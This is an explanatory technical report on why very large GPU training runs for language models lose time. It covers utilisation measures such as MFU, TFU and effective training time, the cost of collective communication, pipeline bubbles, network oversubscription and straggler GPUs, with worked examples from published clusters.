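# Why very large GPU training runs stall: communication waits, hardware faults, and their cost in throughput and power

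## How a large training run works and how lost time is measured

Companies train large language models on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. The largest runs use tens of thousands of GPUs, and in some cases more than 100,000, for weeks or months. In each training step, every GPU computes its share of the work and exchanges results with the others, and none can continue until the exchange is complete. One slow network link or one failed chip can therefore hold up the entire cluster. These stalls last from milliseconds to hours. Waiting GPUs keep drawing power, so a stall wastes electricity as well as training time.

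### From the chip to the building

A GPU's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices, do most of the arithmetic in training. The GPU's theoretical peak is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) these cores can perform per second. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) lists 16-bit peaks of 989 trillion FLOPs per second for NVIDIA's H100 and 2,500 trillion for the newer GB200.

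GPUs sit in nodes (also called servers or hosts), machines with their own CPUs, memory and network cards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an example from the H100 generation, Meta's Llama 3 cluster. Each node held eight GPUs, which exchanged data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest short-range connection. Two nodes shared a rack and its switch, 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods in one building made a cluster of about 24,000. The network could carry everything the GPUs could send within a pod, but only a seventh of that between pods, a shortfall that network engineers call oversubscription.

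An NVLink domain is the group of GPUs that NVLink connects. It has grown from the eight GPUs of an H100 node to the 72 GPUs of a whole rack in NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, where 18 nodes hold four GPUs each. Reflection AI trained its open-weight model Beam on such racks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists speeds of 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU inside the rack, counting both directions, and 400 gigabits per second for each GPU between racks. In one direction, each GPU can therefore transfer 900 gigabytes per second inside the rack and 50 gigabytes per second between racks, an eighteenfold difference.

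A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta joins nearby buildings into one network. In this network, latency is 7 times higher between racks in the same zone of a building than within a rack, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings.

### One training step

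A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a stack of layers. Training changes the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training happens in steps, and every step has the same four parts.

1. In the forward pass, the GPUs run a batch of text through the layers and measure how far the predictions are from the real text.
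2. In the backward pass, they work back from the last layer to the first and compute a gradient for each weight, which tells how a small change in that weight would alter the error.
3. In the gradient exchange, GPUs that worked on different parts of the batch combine their gradients.
4. In the weight update, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the combined gradients to change the weights.

Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token, a rule that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 16 million tokens per step. Its 16,384 GPUs each sustained about 400 trillion FLOPs per second, so a step took around six seconds.

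### Dividing the model among the GPUs

A model of this size does not fit in one GPU's memory, and one GPU would take far too long to train it. Engineers therefore split both the model and the data across GPUs. Large runs almost always combine several ways of splitting them, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance.

Data parallelism makes copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each one its own share of the batch. The replicas work independently until they exchange gradients. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across GPUs, which must then combine partial results within every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs and passes small portions of the batch from one GPU to the next. The last GPU is idle until the first portion reaches it, and the idle time at the start and end of each batch is called the pipeline bubble.

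Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Expert parallelism spreads these experts over the GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts, then sends the results back. Context parallelism splits a long text across GPUs. Sharding can be added to these methods to save memory. Each GPU in a data-parallel group stores only a slice of the gradients, optimizer state and sometimes weights, and fetches other slices when it needs them.

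The main stage of Llama 3 training combined 8-way tensor parallelism with 16 pipeline stages, so each replica of the model occupied 128 GPUs. The cluster ran 128 replicas, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. One process drives each GPU, and its number in the job, called its rank, determines which piece of the model and which part of the data that GPU handles.

Engineers arrange these groups to fit the network. Tensor parallelism needs the most bandwidth and the least delay, so Meta kept it inside a node and spread data parallelism across the building. Reflection kept the pieces of the attention layers and the experts inside the NVLink domain. According to Si and colleagues, tensor-parallel exchanges are often fully exposed, meaning that GPUs sit idle while they wait for them. Pipeline and expert traffic partly overlaps with computation. Data-parallel exchanges are large but often overlap well with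 computation, because a GPU can send one layer's gradients while it computes the next layer's.

### Why every GPU waits for the last

Exchanges such as the gradient sum are collective operations: every member of the group has to take part before any member can have the result. In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, no replica may begin the next step until all have contributed to the current one. Waiting keeps the weights identical in every replica. It also makes the slowest GPU set the pace. If each GPU *i* needs time *t*ᵢ for its share, then to a first approximation

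step time = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Suppose 16,383 GPUs finish a step in 6.0 seconds and one needs 6.6. The step takes 6.6 seconds, and the other GPUs together waste 2.7 GPU-hours waiting. The run has lost 9% of its time, even though the GPUs' average speed has hardly changed.

A GPU that fails is worse than a slow one, because the collective operation never completes. Schedulers also start all parts of such a job together or not at all, a practice called gang scheduling. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) report from two Meta clusters that a single failed component can leave thousands of GPUs idle and that one failed task can force the scheduler to reschedule the whole job.

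### Four kinds of lost time

Lost time falls into four kinds, and the usual measures pick them up in different places.

| Kind of loss | What happens | Measure that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Wait inside a normal step | Nothing is broken, but GPUs wait for exposed communication, a pipeline bubble or the next batch of data | MFU |
| Slow step | A straggler, a worker that still runs but lags behind the rest, lengthens the step for everyone | MFU |
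| Full stop | The job crashes, or it hangs (it stays up but makes no progress), and then has to restart | Effective training time |
| Discarded work | The job returns to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and repeats the steps since then | Effective training time |

Some lost time could count against either measure. After each restart of the Beam run, the GPUs took more than half an hour to return to full speed. Reflection counted this slow period against MFU because the steps contributed to the final model, even though an interruption had caused the slowdown.

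### MFU

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) compares the arithmetic that the model needs with the arithmetic that the hardware could do:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak FLOPs per second per GPU)

Llama 3's training ran at 400 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU against a peak of 989 trillion, a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of about 40%. According to NVIDIA (2026), the paper on Google's PaLM model proposed MFU as a replacement for hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU). HFU counts every operation the chip executes, including those that recompute results to save memory, so it can rise without any gain in training speed. A run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which *MLSYSIM* (2026) uses as a reference case, reached 57.8% HFU but only 46.2% MFU.

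GPUs with an MFU of 40% can be busy for more than 40% of the time, because both measures count only matrix multiplication. Other work takes a long time relative to the few operations it contains. NVIDIA cites measurements on BERT, an older language model, in which matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the FLOPs but only 61% of the running time.

Teams also apply the formula differently and sometimes make mistakes. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, adds a term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Reflection leaves attention out, which changed the total for Beam by about 2%. Mistakes can change the result far more. Pedersen and colleagues found a 288-GPU job with a reported MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best in the fleet, while hardware counters showed 26%. The training software had calculated MFU as if the experts processed data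 at full width, but the model first shrank the data to a quarter of that width. Correcting the error lowered the MFU to 18%.

Number formats also complicate MFU comparisons, because a GPU's peak throughput is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. In one run that the same team followed, engineers switched from mixed formats to 16-bit only. The GPUs did about as much work per second as before, but the reported MFU rose because the peak in the denominator was lower. MFU figures from different runs are comparable only if they use the same FLOP count and assumed peak.

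### Effective training time and interruptions

Effective training time is the share of wall-clock time in which the job makes progress that it keeps. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) writes it as

effective training time = 1 − (time to start + failures × time to recover) ÷ total time

where the time to recover includes shutting down, loading the checkpoint and repeating lost steps. A 100-hour run that needs one hour to start and suffers ten failures of half an hour each scores 94%. Kokolis and colleagues, who call the measure the effective training time ratio (ETTR), also subtract the time that saving checkpoints adds to a run, and they count the hours a job spends in the queue as lost.

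The number of failures in the formula depends on the mean time between interruptions (MTBI), which is elapsed time divided by the number of events that stopped the job and forced a recovery, whether or not a part had broken. Llama 3's training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, an average of one every 2.8 hours, or one every 3.1 hours without the 47 planned ones. Multiplying the MTBI by the number of GPUs makes jobs of different sizes comparable. On 16,384 GPUs, 2.8 hours is about 45,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 27 minutes. Many reliability studies use a related figure, mean time to failure, which counts only failures, so planned maintenance does not shorten it.

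### Useful output, and what "goodput" may mean

The two measures multiply:

useful output ≈ peak FLOPs × MFU while running × effective training time

With 40% MFU and 90% effective training time, a cluster delivers 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of its peak. For 16,384 H100s, that is 5.8 of a possible 16.2 quintillion FLOPs per second, equal to 5,900 GPUs running constantly at peak. Raising MFU from 40% to 44% would increase throughput by the same amount as raising effective training time from 90% to 99%.

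Multiplying MFU by the share of progress kept is correct only if MFU covers every step the job ran, including the slow ones. Beam's MFU was 21% in steady operation but averaged 18% when the slow periods after restarts were included. With Reflection's figure of 77% for kept progress, the average MFU gives 14% of peak, while the steady value gives 16%, which is too high. A separate estimate, applying the six-FLOP rule to the model's size and its 23.8 trillion training tokens, gives about 13%.

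Reflection calls its 77% "goodput", a term with no fixed meaning, and defines it much as others define effective training time. Its total of 21.9 days includes 1.7 days when the cluster served other purposes, and excluding them would raise the figure to about 83%. Kokolis and colleagues define goodput as the productive work of a whole cluster per unit of time. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) uses a still broader definition with three factors: whether all the chips a job needs are available at once, how much time is lost while the job holds them, and how close the program comes to its ideal speed. The last factor overlaps with what MFU measures, so multiplying this kind of goodput by MFU would count the same loss twice.

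Definitions of ETTR vary as well. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports it both for the whole run so far and for a sliding one-hour window, where a single failure has a much larger effect. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) counts attempts that the system has to repeat after a restart as effective time, while most other definitions would count them as waste.

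### Why a "busy" GPU may be doing nothing

The most familiar measure, the GPU utilisation percentage in NVIDIA's monitoring tool nvidia-smi, shows almost none of these losses. In the forum thread *GPU utilization*, a user quotes NVIDIA support's definition of it as the share of the sampling period in which at least one program (a kernel) was running on the GPU. A collective operation is also a kernel. While it waits for data from another GPU that is running late, it repeatedly checks whether the data has arrived, so its own GPU counts as busy.

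*Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading reported GPU utilization can be, using 16 GPUs at Samsung SDS. Utilization was 100% during both computation and communication, although power fell from 940–1,040 watts per GPU during computation to about 640 during communication. In a three-hour hang, fifteen of the sixteen GPUs still showed 100% utilization, while power had dropped to about 190 watts and training speed to zero. The exact wattages apply only to the B300. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) found the same effect when trained models answer requests. On a machine with too few CPU cores, most of the apparent GPU activity was waiting at a barrier.

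MFU would expose such cases, but someone has to build it into each training program. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters, only about a fifth of the workloads reported it. Those that did averaged around 20%, against the 35 to 50% that the reviewers considered healthy. Their alternative, which the December post calls Tensor FLOP Utilization (TFU) and the paper Overall FLOP Utilization, needs only two readings that every recent NVIDIA GPU supplies:

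TFU = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores of an H100 are active in 30% of cycles and the chip runs at 1,500 megahertz out of a maximum of 1,830, TFU is about 25%. A GPU that is only polling for data has a TFU close to zero. On 174 jobs with 6,144 GPUs each, TFU was within one percentage point of MFU on average. The two measures agreed less closely across a more varied set of 608 jobs, where their correlation was 0.53. It rose to 0.78 after the team removed 82 jobs whose reported MFU used faulty FLOP counts.

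Across 54.8 million GPU-hours, NVIDIA found an average TFU of 17.2% for general language-model training, while the best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40%. These values may slightly overstate useful work, since TFU includes repeated computation, as HFU does, and the padding that GPUs add to fill out matrices. Engineers also cannot determine the cause of a low score from TFU alone. In a robotics run on 256 GPUs, TFU was lower than the team expected, and only a detailed trace showed that someone had left a debugging option on, which added a check over the slower CPU network to every collective operation. Utilisation rose 2.5-fold once the option was off.

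## Waiting on communication when nothing is broken

Even a cluster with no faults loses time in every training step, because GPUs need each other's results before they can continue. The loss depends on how much data they exchange, how far it travels, and whether they have other work to do in the meantime.

### Ring all-reduce, step by step

An all-reduce starts with different gradients on every GPU and ends with the same sum on all of them. Sending all the gradients to one GPU to be summed would overload that GPU's network link. The ring algorithm spreads the load by arranging the GPUs in a circle, where each one sends only to the next and receives only from the previous one. With four GPUs, each splits its gradients into four chunks, A to D, and the exchange has two halves.

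1. Reduce-scatter: GPU 1 sends its chunk A to GPU 2, GPU 2 sends B to GPU 3, GPU 3 sends C to GPU 4, and GPU 4 sends D to GPU 1. Each adds the incoming chunk to its own copy and passes the new sum on in the next round. After three rounds, every GPU holds one finished chunk that contains all four contributions.
2. All-gather: the GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring in the same way, but copy them instead of adding. After three more rounds, every GPU has all four.

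With *N* GPUs, each half takes *N* − 1 rounds, and in every round each GPU sends one chunk of size *S*/*N*, where *S* is the size of the gradients on one GPU. If a link carries *B* bytes per second and each transfer also has a fixed delay α, the whole operation takes

time = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*/*B* + 2(*N* − 1)α

The first term is the time for moving data. It approaches 2*S*/*B* and then hardly grows, because a longer ring also has smaller chunks. The second term is pure delay and grows almost in proportion to *N*. For 1 gigabyte of gradients, links of 50 gigabytes per second and a delay of 10 microseconds, the formula gives these times:

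| GPUs in the ring | Moving data | Delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.0 ms | 0.1 ms | 35.1 ms |
| 128 | 39.7 ms | 2.5 ms | 42.2 ms |
| 1,024 | 40.0 ms | 20.5 ms | 60.4 ms |
| 16,384 | 40.0 ms | 327.7 ms | 367.7 ms |

In this example, the delays start to take longer than the data transfer at about 2,000 GPUs. Small messages reach that point with far fewer GPUs. For a 1-megabyte message on a ring of 128 GPUs, the data transfer takes 0.04 milliseconds and the delays take 2.5 milliseconds. The assumed delay is realistic, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports latencies of up to tens of microseconds across Meta's network, but the assumed bandwidth is optimistic. *MoFa* predicts speeds on large clusters by multiplying the bandwidth measured on a small cluster by a decay factor.

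Other algorithms need far fewer rounds. In recursive doubling, GPUs exchange data in pairs and change partners each round, doubling the amount of data each GPU holds. An all-gather among 16,384 GPUs takes 14 rounds this way, instead of the ring's 16,383. Until version 2.23, NCCL offered only the ring for all-gather and reduce-scatter. Si and colleagues describe how Meta added faster algorithms to its own library, NCCLX. On Meta's network, recursive doubling worked best when each GPU exchanged data with its farthest partner first, while the messages were still small.

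In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on up to 512 nodes with eight H100s each. NCCL's all-reduce, which can use a tree instead of a ring, kept its bandwidth well as the number of nodes grew, while the bandwidth of the ring-based all-gather fell. On a crowded network, however, a ring limits the traffic in flight because each GPU communicates with only two neighbours. Meta kept the ring for summing gradients between buildings.

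Large runs also keep their rings short. In the Llama 3 run, a GPU summed gradients only with the GPUs that held the same piece of the model in the other 127 replicas, so each ring had 128 members rather than all 16,384. Each piece had about 3.2 billion parameters, or 12.7 gigabytes of the 32-bit gradients that Meta used for the reduce-scatter. *Meta's H100 clusters*, a reference page on the hardware, lists one 400-gigabit network port per GPU, or 50 gigabytes per second. At full speed, the reduce-scatter would take 0.25 seconds and an all-gather of 16-bit weights another 0.13. Together they would take 6% of a six-second step if the GPUs did nothing else in the meantime.

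### What can hide behind computation

A GPU can compute and communicate at the same time, as long as its next computation does not need the data in transit. If the exchange outlasts the available work, the remainder is exposed:

exposed time = max(0, communication time − computation that can run meanwhile)

Each kind of parallelism needs its own exchanges, and some leave much more room for overlap than others.

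| Parallelism | What the GPUs exchange | Can computation hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data, unsharded | All-reduce of gradients | Mostly, behind the backward pass |
| Data, sharded | All-gather of weights, reduce-scatter of gradients | Mostly, except at the start and end of a step |
| Tensor | All-reduce, or all-gather and reduce-scatter, in every layer | Only by splitting up the matrix multiplications |
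| Pipeline | Direct transfers between neighbouring stages | Partly |
| Context | Attention data from the other parts of the text | Partly in a ring, not with a single all-gather |
| Expert | All-to-all, in which each GPU sends different tokens to every other | Partly |

Communication is hard to overlap with computation at the start and end of a step, because the forward pass cannot begin without the first weights and the last gradients appear only when the backward pass is over. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance reduced the first wait by having the GPUs request those weights at the very beginning of the step, while they are still loading training data.

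Tensor parallelism leaves less room to overlap communication with computation, because a layer needs the combined result of the layer before it. Microsoft Azure therefore keeps tensor and context exchanges on NVLink, according to azinheidarshenas (2026) in *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*. Another approach is to split a matrix multiplication into pieces and start on the first while data for the others is still arriving. Si and colleagues made a tensor-parallel workload 1.57 times as fast this way in a single-node test, although the smaller multiplications were slightly less efficient.

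Engineers sometimes accept the wait. Llama 3's context parallelism gathered all the attention data before computing, which made it easier to support different kinds of attention. For long texts, the wait added relatively little time, because the time to compute attention grows with the square of the text length, while the exchange grows only in proportion to the length.

Overlapping communication with computation also uses some of the GPU's own capacity. NCCL's usual send and receive operations copy data through intermediate buffers, and Si and colleagues found that these copies typically occupied four blocks of 640 threads and slowed the matrix multiplications running alongside. In NCCLX, a CPU thread starts the transfer and the network card moves data directly from its source to its final destination. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware solution in Meta's MTIA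 300 accelerator, which has separate engines for collective operations that leave the compute units free.

Overlapping communication with computation raised MFU from 53.3% to 59.5% when Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 256 GPUs. They added one improvement at a time. Hiding tensor-parallel communication raised MFU by 2.2 percentage points, hiding pipeline communication by 2.5, and hiding data-parallel communication by 1.5.

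### The pipeline bubble

Pipeline parallelism causes a wait that even an infinitely fast network could not remove. Suppose that a model has *p* stages, one per GPU, and that each batch consists of *m* equal portions, called micro-batches. If a stage needs time *t* for the forward and backward pass of one micro-batch, each GPU works for *mt*. Filling and emptying the pipeline adds (*p* − 1)*t*, so in the basic schedule

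idle fraction = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four stages and eight micro-batches, each GPU is idle for 3/11 (27%) of the time. With 32 micro-batches, this drops to 9%.

Interleaving reduces the bubble without enlarging the batch. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues introduced this schedule in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Each GPU holds several small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large group, so the first micro-batch reaches the last GPU sooner. With *v* groups per GPU, the ratio of idle time to computing time falls from (*p* − 1)/*m* to (*p* − 1)/(*vm*). The GPUs have to pass data between stages more often, but throughput rose by 10% or more in the paper's tests. Meta's papers on Llama 3 also describe the bubble as the ratio of idle time to computing time, which is always larger than the idle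 share of total time.

The number of micro-batches mattered in training Llama 3. Each step used a batch of 16 million tokens in sequences of about 8,000, so each of the 128 replicas had only 16 sequences to feed a pipeline of 16 stages. With one sequence per micro-batch, the basic schedule would have left the GPUs idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%. Interleaving with eight groups of one layer each would cut that to about 10%.

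Using fewer stages would also shrink the bubble, but *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta could not do so because the model would have needed more tensor parallelism to fit in memory. The GPUs would then have spent more time in exchanges that computation cannot hide. Meta did even out the stages by removing one layer from the first, which also had to store the model's input table, and one from the last, which also had to compute the output. This is why the model has 126 layers instead of 128.

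Late transfers between stages make the bubble larger. Running extra micro-batches at the start keeps the GPUs busy while data is on its way, but uses more memory.

### The network between racks and buildings

The ring formula assumes that every link runs at full speed, but oversubscribed links cannot give all GPUs full speed at once. Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs is oversubscribed 1:2.8 between the zones of a building and between buildings. If every GPU with a 50-gigabyte-per-second port sent data to another zone at the same time, each would get about 18 gigabytes per second. In the Llama 3 network, where the ratio was 1:7, each would have gotten about 7 gigabytes per second.

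Placing work carefully avoids much of this shortfall. A pod of 3,072 GPUs in the Llama 3 cluster had room for 24 complete replicas. If the rings go through all the replicas in one pod before moving to the next, only one GPU in 24 sends gradients out of the pod, well below the one in seven that the network could support at full speed. An all-to-all exchange between pods would exceed that limit. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) likewise keep each replica inside one zone or building, so only gradient sums travel between buildings. A normal step at that scale takes about 20 seconds, which leaves plenty of computation to overlap with the sums.

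Oversubscription may be even higher in newer clusters. For Prometheus, a cluster planned at one gigawatt, Meta describes a typical ratio of about 4.5:1 where each building's network connects to the layer that joins the buildings.

Distance also adds delay. Latency between Meta's buildings is up to 30 times the latency within a rack. To keep a long link busy, a sender needs enough data in flight to fill the link until the first confirmation comes back. At 50 gigabytes per second and a round trip of 30 microseconds, that is 1.5 megabytes. Si and colleagues found that NCCL's chunks of 128 to 512 kilobytes were too small to make up for the delays between zones.

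Sending everything at once makes data pile up in the switches. When Meta's engineers first removed the intermediate copies and handed whole messages to the network, performance was disappointing. They went back to sending smaller pieces and limited the amount of data in flight according to distance, allowing more between buildings than within a rack. Together with other network changes, this reduced the build-up in switches to about a tenth of its level during Llama 3 training.

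Even a network with enough total capacity can have overloaded links. When several paths are equally long, a switch usually picks one by applying a fixed formula to the addresses in a packet, so all packets in a flow take the same route. This method, called equal-cost multipath (ECMP), works well for thousands of small flows, but training produces a few very large ones. If four flows choose at random among eight paths, there is a 59% chance that at least two share a path. Each of those two then gets half the speed while other paths are unused, and the whole collective has to wait for them.

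Engineers can make such collisions rarer in several ways. For Llama 3, Meta divided the traffic between two GPUs into 16 flows and had the switches use more of each packet's header when choosing a path. ByteDance gave each link leading up from a rack switch twice the bandwidth of a link leading down to a server, so two flows could share it without slowing down. It also connected each server's eight network cards to eight different switches. A more thorough method is to send the packets of one flow over many paths. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta does this in its cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Microsoft's network for the same generation of GPUs does it with Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC).

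Spreading the traffic does not help when many GPUs send to the same destination. The last switch fills up and signals its neighbours to pause, which can also delay traffic bound for other destinations. All-to-all exchanges caused this problem at ByteDance, whose engineers wrote a new control method that slows senders earlier. Meta trained Llama 3 without such a method and relied on switches with large buffers. Different kinds of traffic can also interfere with each other. Chu and colleagues found that at larger scales, the reduce-scatter of gradients slowed the transfers between pipeline stages.

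### What happens when companies add GPUs

Engineers can test how well training scales by keeping the total batch size constant, so each GPU gets less work as the cluster grows, or by keeping the work per GPU constant and letting the batch grow. The first method is closer to real training, because too large a batch can make a model learn less from the same data.

| Test | Number of GPUs | Held constant | Result |
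|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 3,072 to 12,288 | Total batch | MFU from 59.1% to 55.2% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 8,192 to 16,384 | Total batch | MFU from 43% to 41% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 128 to 2,048 | Work per GPU | Throughput per GPU down 37% |
| Azure, 405 billion parameters | 7,168 to 8,192 | Work per GPU | Step time from 1.273 to 1.271 seconds |

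In the MegaScale test, four times as many GPUs processed 3.7 times as many tokens per second. A step took 6.34 seconds on the largest cluster, while perfect scaling would have brought it down to 5.9. Utilization with Megatron-LM, the open-source software that ByteDance started from, fell from 48.7% to 41.2% over the same range, so better software clearly helped. Part of MegaScale's lead came from changes to the model, which ran some layers in parallel and limited attention to a window of recent tokens. The tests ran on NVIDIA's Ampere chips, the generation before the H100.

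*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes its smaller decline to the smaller batch for each replica, and the bubble formula supports this. Each replica processed 32 sequences per step at 8,192 GPUs and 16 at 16,384. If each micro-batch held one sequence and each GPU held eight groups of layers, this change would raise the idle fraction from 5.5% to 10.5%. That alone would lower MFU from 43% to just under 41%.

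The steepest fall in the table comes from a test in which Fernandez and colleagues trained a small model with sharded data parallelism alone, so every GPU took part in every all-gather and reduce-scatter. These exchanges took longer as the cluster grew, while the computation on each GPU stayed the same. Above 128 GPUs, the exchanges outlasted the computation running alongside them, and the GPUs had to wait. Sixteen times as many GPUs produced only ten times the throughput. On 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53%, which made up for most of the loss. A company training a frontier model would combine several kinds of parallelism from the start, so the 37% fall shouldn't be used to predict the loss in large runs.

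In their comparison of two chip generations, the same training job reached an MFU of 59.7% on A100s but only 40.8% on H100s, with the best settings for each. The H100 does more than three times as many 16-bit operations per second, but its NVLink and memory bandwidth are only about 50% higher. Computation finishes sooner and leaves less time to hide communication, so a faster GPU can speed up training but spend a larger share of its time waiting.

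Better communication software can recover some of this time. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened Llama 4 training steps by up to 12% compared with NCCL, the best result among several cluster sizes.

Meta also bought more bandwidth. NVIDIA's reference design for the GB200 gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second between racks, and Meta doubled that to 100. Its servers needed one CPU for every GPU instead of one for every two, and each group of 72 GPUs had to be spread over two racks. Ardestani and colleagues chose the faster network based on estimates, rather than measurements, of its advantage at different cluster sizes, and because they expected the cluster to become part of a one-gigawatt site. For an exchange as large as Llama 3's, doubling the bandwidth would cut the transfer time from 0.38 to 0.19 seconds, but it would shorten the step only to the extent that the GPUs had been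 waiting for the transfer. The network between racks uses 8 to 9% of the data centre's 150 megawatts.

### How much waiting remains

Microsoft's result from June 2026 suggests that the network between racks can slow training only slightly on current hardware. Microsoft used 8,192 GB200 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B to the target set by MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in just over seven minutes. According to azinheidarshenas, communication between racks added about 20 milliseconds of exposed time to a 1.27-second step, or 1.6%. NVIDIA reports that in the same benchmark round, 8,192 GB300 GPUs trained the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes, with all-to-all communication hidden behind computation.

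The 1.6% excludes the time that computation waited on tensor and context exchanges over NVLink, for which Microsoft gives no figure. Microsoft also did not run the same job without MRC, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to multipath routing. The scaling test compares 112 racks with 128, an increase of only 14%. Microsoft calls the outcome 99.8% efficiency, although the larger cluster was slightly faster. A seven-minute benchmark on 8,192 GPUs in one network is also weak evidence of how a run of several months across several buildings would perform.

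Multipath routing makes collisions rarer and uses idle links, but it cannot add capacity to an oversubscribed network layer or shorten the distance between buildings. Overlap can hide communication only when there is enough computation to run at the same time. Llama 3's 0.38-second exchange fits easily into a six-second step. With sixteen times as many GPUs and the same batch, each GPU would have about 0.37 seconds of computation per step, roughly as long as the exchange. Each replica would also receive only one sequence, which cannot keep a 16-stage pipeline busy.

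Neither method helps when one GPU reaches the exchange late.

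## Slow workers that hold back the whole job

A GPU can reach an exchange late because it runs more slowly than the others or has more work to do. Either kind of straggler makes all the other GPUs wait. Large jobs have so many GPUs that even a delay that is very rare on any one GPU can slow most steps.

### How rare delays add up

Suppose that each of *n* workers has a probability *p* of being slow in any given step, independently of the others. The step runs at full speed only if all of them are on time, so

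probability of a slow step = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each worker is slow in one step out of 10,000 (*p* = 0.0001), the formula gives these results:

| Workers | Share of steps that are slow |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% |
| 128 | 1.3% |
| 1,024 | 9.7% |
| 16,384 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If a slow worker takes 10% longer than usual, steps on 16,384 GPUs take about 8% longer on average, even though each GPU's own average time rises by only 0.001%.

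Ordinary variation between workers also slows larger jobs more. If workers' times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1% of the mean, the slowest of 8 workers takes on average 1.4% longer than the mean, and the slowest of 16,384 takes about 4% longer.

Real delays are often not independent. A hot afternoon slows many GPUs in the same steps, so more steps are unaffected than the formula predicts. A GPU that is always slow delays every step, so for such GPUs the formula gives the chance that a job contains at least one.

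### Replaying a job without its stragglers

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time ByteDance's training jobs lost to stragglers. It covers 3,079 jobs from January to May 2024 that each used at least 128 GPUs, and 3.6% of them used 5,000 or more. For about one step in ten, ByteDance's software recorded when each forward pass, backward pass and data exchange started and ended.

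These records show how long a job took, but not how long it would have taken without stragglers. Speeding up one slow operation may save no time if the GPUs then have to wait for another. The researchers therefore replayed each job in a simulator, in four steps.

1. They grouped operations that should take equally long, such as the forward passes of all micro-batches in all replicas and pipeline stages.
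2. For exchanges, they separated the transfer from the wait before it. Data can move only when the last participant is ready, so the transfer time is the end time minus the latest start time in the group.
3. They replaced the computation times in each group with their average, as if the GPUs had shared the same total work evenly. For transfers they used the median, because a few very long delays from unstable network links would have distorted the average.
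4. They replayed the job with these new times. Each operation started as soon as the operations it depended on had finished, and each transfer started when all its participants were ready.

The slowdown *S* compares two simulated times:

*S* = time with the recorded durations ÷ time without stragglers

share of GPU-hours wasted = 1 − 1/*S*

A job with a slowdown of 1.25 wastes 20% of its GPU-hours. To measure the effect of one group of workers, the researchers kept that group's recorded times and evened out the times of all other workers.

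The method was checked by deliberately slowing one GPU in a test job. The measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of the GPU-hours in the study. The worst-affected 10% of jobs lost at least 21.3% of their GPU-hours, and the worst 1% lost at least 45%.

Most steps in a straggling job were about equally slow, which points to lasting causes rather than brief disturbances. The delays came mainly from computation, not data transfers. Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown. This is consistent with the formula for rare delays, because an uneven division of work can slow every step in a job of any size. ByteDance's engineers also watched the largest jobs closely, and the jobs with long texts, which suffered more from stragglers, were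 usually smaller.

### Uneven work and badly timed pauses

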